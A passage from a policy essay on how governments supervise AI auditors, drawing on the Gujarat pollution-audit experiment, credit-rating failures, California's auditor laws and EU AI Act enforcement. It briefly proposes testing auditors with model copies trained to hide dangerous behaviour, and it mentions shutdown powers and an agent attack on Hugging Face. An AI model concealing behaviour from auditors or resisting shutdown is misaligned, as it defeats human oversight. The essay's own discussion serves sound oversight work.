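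Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay in the second year helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Higher pay without back-checks does little to stop an auditor from taking money on the side, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work.

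### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment do not depend on what the auditor measures, so a government could use both for AI. It could fund the pool with a levy on developers, like the one New York has for its supervising office. Officials could assign the auditors, as Governor Newsom's panel suggested.

Assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few organisations can test frontier models, and those that can are specialised, so a biology team may be unable to test cybersecurity. Officials would probably have to draw at random from a short list for each subject. If a list had only two or three names, a developer would soon face the same auditor again, and both would have reasons to stay on good terms.

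The back-checks are the hardest part to copy. A second team could rerun the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same model. This would expose an auditor who had invented results or skipped tests, which seems to have been the main problem in Gujarat. To expose an auditor who had deliberately chosen easy tests, the second team would have to devise its own attacks on the model. Even if it found a danger that the first team had missed, the first team might have been less skilled or unlucky rather than lenient.

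The colleges in Gujarat measured the same thing as the auditors, by the same standard method, and the researchers could average over hundreds of readings. An AI auditor with two or three clients would produce far fewer results to compare. Paying AI auditors for accuracy could even do harm, because the best way to match a back-check might be to run only the tests that everyone else runs, whereas in Gujarat it was to measure properly. An auditor who looked for new kinds of danger could lose money because its results differed from the back-check.

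A supervisor could also test the auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the supervisor secretly changes what the auditor is supposed to observe and checks whether the auditor reports the change. For AI, a developer could train a copy of its model to hide a dangerous behaviour, and the supervisor could give that copy to the auditor as if it were the real one. The supervisor would then know what the auditor should find, which an ordinary back-check can't establish. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would not prove that an auditor could find every flaw. But an auditor that repeatedly missed obvious planted flaws should lose its licence.

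### Credit ratings before 2008

Clark and Hadfield themselves describe a well-known failure of private gatekeepers. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades. In the 1930s the US government began to use them in regulation, for example by barring banks from buying low-rated securities. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of a few approved agencies. That decade, the agencies also began charging the companies that issued the securities. The agencies' customers were now companies that needed good ratings to sell to banks and pension funds.

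The credit rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many securities backed by risky mortgages, then suddenly cut whole classes of them to junk status in 2008. Nobody had been checking the agencies properly. The SEC had shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. A new office created after the crisis reviewed each agency every year, but its public reports did not name the agencies that had broken the rules.

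Clark and Hadfield conclude that a regulatory market needs well-funded government oversight, real competition and a believable threat to remove a bad regulator. Governments could not believably threaten to remove the rating agencies because so many rules and contracts depended on their ratings. AI verifiers could become equally hard to remove if insurers, courts and government buyers all came to rely on certificates from two or three of them.

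Clark and Hadfield's point about competition is more doubtful. They see the dominance of two agencies as part of the problem, but their evidence also suggests that competition can lower standards. After errors damaged S&P's reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by issuers probably had more business at stake.

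### Scholl's objection and the replies

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl uses the example of the rating agencies to argue against both Fathom's plan and the similar one by Hadfield and Clark. He argues that before 2008, a bank that could not get an AAA rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten an agency's survival. He expects AI verifiers to respond to the same incentives by doing the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

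Scholl doubts that customers would correct this. People who buy a building usually want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. He also notes that Fathom's verifiers, unlike the private regulators in the Hadfield and Clark plan, could not impose real penalties without cutting off their own income.

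Scholl was responding to an article by Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive and co-founder, which argued that IVOs working to government-defined standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not kept them out of politics. Freedman's argument is also mainly about political pressure, whereas the rating agencies failed under commercial pressure. Fathom's answer to commercial pressure is that safer developers will gain customers, and that states will revoke the licences of IVOs that lose their independence. This relies on the customers that Scholl distrusts and on states noticing a loss of independence in time.

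Hadfield and Clark, though not replying to Scholl, also acknowledge that private regulators might win business by helping their clients cheat on the government's goals. Their remedies are to monitor results, revoke licences and limit any one regulator's share of the market. They also expect regulators to expose rivals that win clients by cheating. That is plausible, but a rival cannot easily see inside a developer that has hired someone else, and a regulator known for making accusations may find it harder to attract clients. Hadfield and Clark say that the rating agencies had no formal government oversight and so don't show that a properly supervised market would fail. This is a fair reply, but it means the whole scheme depends on a government with the money, skill and political will to supervise it.

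### Which objections a central pool would meet

A central pool combined with random assignment would largely answer Scholl's complaint about shopping for a lenient auditor. Both parts are necessary. If developers paid into a pool but still chose their auditors, auditors could still earn more by being lenient. Each assignment would also have to last for several audits, or a developer could wait for a more lenient auditor before submitting its riskiest model.

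The pool would only partly solve the problem of speed and cost. A fixed fee stops auditors from undercutting each other, but they can increase their profit by doing less work. The supervisor would still need back-checks, planted flaws or minimum hours from qualified staff.

Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. But auditors in Gujarat still competed for the accuracy bonus under random assignment. An AI supervisor could similarly give more work to auditors who found serious problems or developed useful new tests, so that auditors competed to impress the supervisor instead of the developers. This would keep some of the innovation that Hadfield and Clark want, but only if the supervisor could recognise good work. Its mistakes would also affect the whole market.

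A pool would not make the government's standards stricter. It also would not solve the problem of late penalties, since a disaster could come years after an auditor had collected its fee. The supervisor could withhold part of each fee for several years and keep it if a serious failure came to light, much like the vigilant payment in the model by Bova and colleagues. Auditors might also be lenient with a developer they hoped to work for later, whoever paid for the audit.

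A pool would also be hard to combine with a voluntary scheme such as Fathom's. A developer that disliked its assigned verifier could withdraw, unless it badly wanted the seal or the legal protection. The plants in Gujarat could not withdraw, because the penalty for failing to submit an audit was closure and loss of water and electricity.

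## California's independent verification organizations

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that made California the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. SB 813, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence and their reports.

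Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 expressly allows them to operate without an audit, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. California has therefore started to supervise auditors before requiring anyone to use them. The advantage is that the state can work out which auditors are competent before developers have to hire them. The main weakness is that the state gave itself more power to approve and remove auditors than to see their work.

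### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Legislators replaced its contents with a plan for AI, which they rewrote several times. The table shows the main versions listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who approves verifiers | What verifiers apply | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first AI version | Attorney General, for three years at a time | Their own risk plans | Certification is a defence |
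| 2025, amended | Attorney General | Their own plans, within state minimum requirements | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Their own plans | None specified |
| Mid-2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Two tiers of state standards | An audit is relevant evidence |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Methods they propose when they apply | An audit is relevant evidence |

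The 2025 bill closely resembled Fathom's plan for private verifiers to certify models. Fathom was still sponsoring the bill in mid-2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the first version, a developer could have defeated an injured person's claim by showing that the model was certified. An amendment let the injured person overcome this defense with evidence that the developer had been careless. It also gave the state more control over verifiers by requiring the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for them.

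The legal protection also gave the state power over verifiers, because a verifier that lost its approval could no longer offer the protection and would have lost clients. The January 2026 version dropped the protection, which weakened the threat of losing approval. The state kept some direct control, because the new commission could write regulations and verifiers had to carry out the plans they had submitted.

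The mid-2026 draft would have given the state published standards for judging IVOs. A seven-member commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the law's requirements. If an IVO had approved a model that clearly failed a published standard, the state could have shown that the IVO was lenient. Later amendments removed the commission and both sets of standards. The agency must now consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

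Legislators also changed two definitions between a late draft and the final act. The draft defined an audit as a check on whether a system met the minimum safety and security requirements in state law. In the final act, an audit covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, so an auditor can complete one without judging how dangerous the model is. The draft also excluded any IVO that depended financially on the company it assessed. The final act rules out only operational and management dependence and lets the company pay the IVO at market rates.

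### How an organisation gains and loses IVO status

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and supply any documents the agency needs to verify this. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

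An IVO may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. Support other than fees is harder to classify. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that METR used free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If METR applied to become an IVO, the agency would have to decide whether relying on a developer's own models for its work counts as operational dependence.

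The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. These grounds are broad enough to cover an IVO that is lenient with its clients.

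The agency can take action against an IVO for misrepresentations in an audit report, but it may struggle to get the evidence because the act does not require anyone to send it the audit report. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. This annual report summarises the IVO's methods and describes changes to its governance, funding and application information, but it does not have to name clients or give the results of any assessment.

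The agency could ask applicants to agree to hand over their reports, since it writes the application requirements. It is unclear whether the act allows this. An IVO could argue that the legislature listed what IVOs must report and did not include their findings.

### The register of auditors

AB 1405 covers a wider group than SB 813. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The bill defines covered audits as SB 813 does. A check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably would not, because it examined how the agents behaved rather than whether OpenAI complied with state law. Much of the most useful work on frontier systems could therefore fall outside the register.

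Registration requires auditors to disclose information more than it tests their competence. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to list the California laws they audit under, their certifications and the standards they apply, and to explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor.

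The rules on independence are stricter than those on registration:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the developer.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
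- An individual may not seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

The 2025 version would also have banned auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final act lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. The old ban would have made it harder for small audit firms to recruit, because the same few people are qualified to work for auditors and developers. But without it, auditors have a reason to please a developer that might later hire them.

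The auditor's report must set out the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. The auditor must also state whether the developer followed its internal safety standards, so far as these are within scope, and record anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The record of gaps could be very useful to a supervisor, who could see where the auditor had relied on the developer's word. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the developer.

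Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, obtain the information it needs, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, it must explain why and give the auditor a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem. The act sets no fine of its own.

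AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the act, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The board has long experience of disciplining auditors, but judging whether someone tested an AI model properly requires different skills.

### When the laws start

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register.

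Newsom's executive order N-9-26 of 18 September made these deadlines earlier. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the IVO criteria. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. The December date fits better with the article's statement that the order made some deadlines about a year earlier. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so registration will be optional for at least the first year.

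### An imagined audit

This hypothetical audit takes place in 2029, when both laws apply in full. In its safety framework, a developer promises to run a biological-weapons test on any new model before staff use it widely. Hundreds of engineers then use a new model for six weeks before anyone tests it. The developer hires a registered auditor, which is also an IVO, to check whether it has followed its framework. The auditor notices the six weeks of use but accepts the explanation that it was "limited", and reports that the developer complied.

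| Stage | What happens | What the state learns about the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The developer chooses the auditor and agrees the scope and fee | Nothing beyond the auditor's registration and IVO application |
| Investigation | The auditor accepts the explanation | Nothing, unless somebody reports it |
| Report | The auditor sends its report to the developer | Nothing, unless the developer shares or publishes it |
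| Annual IVO report | The auditor summarises its methods | Whether the methods look sound on paper |
| Complaint | Somebody alleges misconduct | The agency can investigate and ask for the auditor's records |
| Lawsuit | The model harms someone, and the developer cites the audit in court | The victim's lawyers may expose the leniency |

The state could see the leniency only in the last two stages, and only if somebody else acts first. The developer has no reason to complain about a favourable audit. The auditor's own employees might complain, and AB 1405 bans the auditor from retaliating against them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor broke the rules. A member of the developer's safety staff could also report the early use to the Attorney General under SB 53's protections, and the Attorney General might then ask why the audit had missed it.

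An investigation would still have to show that the auditor broke a rule. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but no such standard specifies how many engineers count as limited use, so the auditor could say it made an honest judgement. The auditor's records would help the investigation most if they showed that the auditor had left the six weeks out of its report altogether.

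California plans to supervise another group of auditors more closely. Starting in 2028, data brokers, which trade in personal information, must have an independent audit every three years. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* describes draft regulations that would let the state's privacy agency demand any audit report. The draft rules would also bar auditors from relying mainly on what managers told them, and would require an executive to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company had not tried to influence the audit.

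With a similar power over AI audits, the agency in the imagined case could request a random sample of reports every year and have its own specialists review the evidence behind them. This would be cheaper than repeating the tests, which is what the back-checkers did in Gujarat, but it would not find evidence the auditor never collected. Illinois officials will receive the yearly audits that their state requires from 2028, so they may know more than California's officials about auditors working for Californian companies.

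### What evaluators and critics want

At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs because they want the labs "to continue to work with us", the news outlet CalMatters reported. Evaluators told Bauer-Kahan much the same, according to Jefferson Public Radio: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". These few accounts don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they come from the evaluators themselves, who have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own work.

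In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same level of access as its own safety staff. The two California laws address conflicts of interest but leave access and publication to the contract between auditor and developer. If several groups had equal access, each could notice what another had missed, and a developer would find it harder to punish a critical evaluator by dropping it.

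Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, citing the failure of the rating agencies. Anthropic has also endorsed a pool. Siegel-Singh thinks evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their work. Sharing results would give the state some of the information it lacks without it having to hire many more specialists, although developers would probably object to sharing the most sensitive ones.

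Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may have their models tested mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that when organisations assess their systems only because the law requires it, they tend to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes inside the company.

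O'Shaughnessy's warning is plausible, but voluntary audits have a worse problem. A developer with something to hide can decline, and those that volunteer are likely to be the ones that expect to pass. A legal duty would at least cover the companies that most need checking. How much they do beyond the minimum would depend on the standard and on whether anyone checks the auditors. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also recommend that audits examine incentives inside companies, which a checklist of technical tests would miss.

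### The November recommendations

In his September order, Newsom also asked experts for advice on going further. According to Random Lengths News, the proposals he sent them included placing an IVO inside each frontier company and having IVOs verify that a shutdown mechanism works. Another proposal was to have IVOs verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments against standards that an IVO considered adequate, which would have let private auditors decide how strict the test should be.

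The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets. The governor's office summarises the report in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the report's proposals, independent testing would become mandatory. Verifiers would work to the state's baseline standards, an approach much closer to the mid-2026 draft of SB 813 than to the act Newsom signed.

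According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state license IVOs and be able to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack technical expertise. Developers would have to use licensed verifiers, so losing a licence could put a verifier out of business. Revocation would therefore be a stronger threat than losing a designation is now, though the state could find it as hard to carry out as governments did with the rating agencies.

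The report suggests only that California consider having state officials assign auditors. Assignment would relieve the pressure that Saurous described. To learn whether an auditor had done a good job, officials would also need its unredacted findings and the staff to examine them.

The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, and not to hiring those staff. This could help indirectly if auditors were allowed to use CalCompute and so depended less on free computing from developers. But a surcharge that paid for back-checks would do more to keep auditors honest.

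One recommendation would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refuses to contain it. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. This would be a true step-in power, and much faster than the lawsuit California brought against OpenAI. It would work only if officials knew about the danger in time. In July, Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, so state officials would not have known which developer to order.

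The report also proposes letting the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they spend on automating this work. Disclosure would be useful even without a cap, because officials could compare the figures with what an auditor had reported. A cap would make it more important to have an auditor who could check the figures, because developers would have a reason to understate them.

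None of these recommendations has legal force, and the main ones would bind developers only if the legislature passed new laws. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom will leave office before they can pass most of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement did not mention licensing or assigning auditors. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation, but he did not endorse every proposal.

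Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects other states to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If California makes audits mandatory that soon, the agency will have to approve its first IVOs while developers are already looking for auditors. The pressure to approve enough IVOs to meet demand would make this a poor time to decide how strict the criteria should be.

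## The European Union: national authorities, certifiers and the AI Office

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires outside certification of some AI systems, but many member states are still setting up the authorities that will approve the certifiers. California, by contrast, began supervising AI auditors before it required anyone to hire one.

The act delegates oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, largely to national authorities and private certifiers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models itself, through its AI Office. A model is the trained network and a system is a product built on it, so ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's models.

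The delegated branch still matters for frontier AI because other companies build high-risk systems on frontier models. If a German firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool.

### Who applies the act

Each of the 27 member states needs at least two kinds of authority, though one organisation can fill both roles. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale or in use, and can order them off the market. A notifying authority approves and monitors the certifiers, known as notified bodies because the state notifies the Commission of each one it approves. Developers normally choose and pay their notified body. A certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so a developer has a reason to look for a lenient body.

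Notified bodies assess AI in some products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Among the act's stand-alone high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and education, only biometric systems can require a notified body. Developers assess the other systems themselves, and a national authority can check them afterwards.

Developers of general-purpose models answer directly to the Commission rather than to a national authority. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

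### What the EU moved to the centre in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. It made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts. The AI Office also became the only supervisor of AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

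The recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, give two main reasons. The Commission already had sole charge of general-purpose models, so it made sense for the same office to supervise products that the models' developers build on them. The Commission also already supervised the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and a fault in one of these platforms can harm people across the EU.

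The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. States that had not prepared therefore helped to delay the rules for everyone. In practice, delegation gave them a say over when the rules would start, which nothing in the original act provided for.

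The amendment also gave the Commission a strong power to step in. If a system under the AI Office's sole supervision needs certification, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can take the task away at once. The developer still pays the notified body but applies to the Commission for the assessment. This partly separates paying an examiner from choosing one, as the experiment in Gujarat did. However, the power will apply to few systems, because those left after the exceptions are mainly biometric.

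In return, the member states got a modest check on the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and give its reasons if it declines.

### The late authorities

Article 70 of the act required every state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. A month later, only seven had officially named theirs, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). In November 2026, 16 states were still late, according to a Politico report relayed in ot.gr's *Ευρώπη* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority. The other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. The Commission confirmed this count.

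The delay matters more because parts of the act already apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the act has banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. A worker in one of the six states may have no national AI authority to complain to.

Naming an authority also addresses only the first of the four questions about faithful application. Article 70 requires states to give their authorities enough money, equipment and expert staff, and to report on these resources to the Commission every two years. But the states judge for themselves whether the resources are adequate. The Commission passes their reports to a board of national representatives, which can only make recommendations. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "Most member states are almost broke" and that they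 were losing AI specialists to companies that paid much more (PYMNTS, *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*).

The Commission's strongest tool against a member state that misses a deadline is an infringement proceeding. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the state to the EU's Court of Justice. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can go back to court and ask for a fine. The court can impose a fine in its first judgment when a state is late in writing a directive into national law, but the AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win two cases before the state could be fined. This could easily take longer than the time left before the high-risk rules begin.

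Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in November to start formal proceedings against the late states. Much earlier, in September 2025, 31 digital rights groups had argued that the Commission's lack of response was encouraging governments to hesitate, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*.

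The Commission has criticised Estonia for its delay in setting up AI supervision and called for it to act quickly, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, replied that preparations were under way but that the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term. She attributed part of the delay to the EU's decision to amend its AI legislation in the meantime. This is a fair point, since a government that had legislated early might have had to rewrite its law.

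Pakosta also thinks the EU should have a central authority for AI oversight, and says that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister have led efforts on this. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, needs roughly the same range of expertise as Germany to judge a given AI system, but has far fewer specialists to hire and far fewer systems for them to examine. A central authority would spare it from duplicating that expertise. But the proposal also gives governments that are late in setting up a national authority a reason to wait, because the authority would be partly wasted if the EU soon took over its work.

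Hungary poses a harder problem than lateness. The digital rights groups pointed to a new Hungarian law that lets police use facial recognition to monitor Pride events, a use that legal experts say the AI Act prohibits. If they are right, an authority appointed by Hungary would have to enforce the act against Hungary's own police. More staff and money would do little to make this easier, and an infringement proceeding might be the only effective remedy.

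### When national authorities disagree

The act has a procedure for when one state is stricter than the others. Suppose the Dutch authority finds that a recruitment system sold across the EU discriminates against older applicants. Under Article 79, the authority first orders the company to correct the problem within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can provisionally ban or recall the system in the Netherlands, and must inform the Commission and the other states.

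They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the act bans. If nobody objects, the law treats the Dutch measure as justified, and the other states must restrict the system too. If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission reviews it under Article 81. It must decide within six months of the Dutch notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it sides with the Dutch authority, every state must act against the system; otherwise, the Dutch authority must lift its measure.

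This procedure lets one vigilant authority protect people in states whose authorities are weak or do not exist. It partly offsets the danger that the most lenient state will set the standard for the whole EU. But if all 27 authorities overlook a dangerous system, the procedure never starts, because the Commission has no decision to review. To find out whether national authorities are too lenient, the Commission would need to examine some of the cases they closed or never opened.

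### Checks on notified bodies

The act's rules for notified bodies are more demanding than California's for independent verification organizations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the sequence in the full amended text.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body cannot sell consultancy that might conflict with this independence, and it must have enough in-house expertise to judge work it subcontracts. The notifying authority checks that the body meets these requirements. Under Article 28, the officials who approve the body cannot be the ones who assessed it.

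Other states and the Commission can also object to a certifier before it starts work. Under Article 30, they have two weeks if the certifier has a certificate from a national accreditation body, and two months if the approving state relies on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the approval was justified. Two weeks is very short for officials who may know the certifier only from its file, so they will probably have to trust the accreditation.

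Article 34 requires a notified body to give the notifying authority all relevant documents on request, including those it received from the developer. California's agency has no such routine access to audit reports. The notifying authority could review the evidence behind a random sample of certificates every year, but the act does not require it to do so or to repeat any of the tests.

Article 37 provides a check on the notifying authority. If there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence, the Commission must investigate where necessary, and can demand the information behind the state's approval. If it finds that the body no longer meets the requirements, it asks the state to correct the problem. If the state fails to do so, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation. A government therefore cannot protect a lax certifier indefinitely, but the Commission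 first needs a reason for doubt, and a scandal in another industry shows that this can take a long time to emerge.

### The certifier that missed the breast-implant fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. An estimated 300,000 or more women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system.

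According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French authorities established in 2010 that PIP had used industrial silicone.

The woman who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. But the court held that EU law at the time required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, a supervisor who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure could have missed the danger.

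In 2013, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. New EU rules also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. Under the EU's 2017 medical-device law, the joint team normally has three experts, who take part when a state first approves a notified body and again in its periodic reassessments.

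The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 a few years later. Some left because of cost or mergers, and a smaller group is not necessarily better. Still, a fall of roughly a quarter after outside scrutiny began suggests that national authorities had approved some certifiers that their peers would have rejected.

The stricter system also created a backlog. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications for certificates under the new medical-device law and issued about 2,000, by the Commission's count. The EU then gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to get their certificates, so that useful products would not disappear from hospitals. AI certifiers could face a similar backlog before the 2028 deadline, which would put the authorities under pressure to approve certifiers quickly.

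The AI Act has no general system of joint assessments, although certifiers differ in competence for AI at least as much as they did for implants. The 2026 amendment allows certifiers of some products to apply once for approval under both the product law and the AI Act, so the joint teams for medical devices may also assess competence in AI. Extending joint assessment to every notified body under the act would be sensible. The work would be manageable because there would be few such bodies at first, and experts from other states have less reason to protect a local company.

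### Each developer still writes its own framework

The developer's own safety staff are the subordinate body for frontier models, as in California, so the Commission has no certifier or national authority to check. Most leading developers apply the law through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025.

The code is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law, with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta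 must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the safety chapter, each developer writes a framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must define levels of risk, say which it considers acceptable and justify the choice. The code lists the subjects and steps but leaves the thresholds to the developer, so two signatories could treat the same biological capability differently, as they could under California's law.

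The AI Office has two advantages over California's officials. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model's risks, normally before they release the model. It can also find that a company broke the law while following a lax framework, because Article 55 of the act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they promise in their own documents. The 2026 amendment confirms that codes of practice do not create a legal presumption of compliance.

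Article 55 is so general that the AI Office would have to argue each case on its facts. But the Office receives all the frameworks, so it could compare them and reject the weakest. If five developers stop and reassess a model at a certain level of ability, a sixth that does not will have to explain why. This works only if some developers are strict.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They escalate roughly from asking questions to removing a model from the market.

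| Article | Power | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risk | The panel needs reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as having systemic risk |
| 91 | Require documents and information | The evidence comes from the developer |
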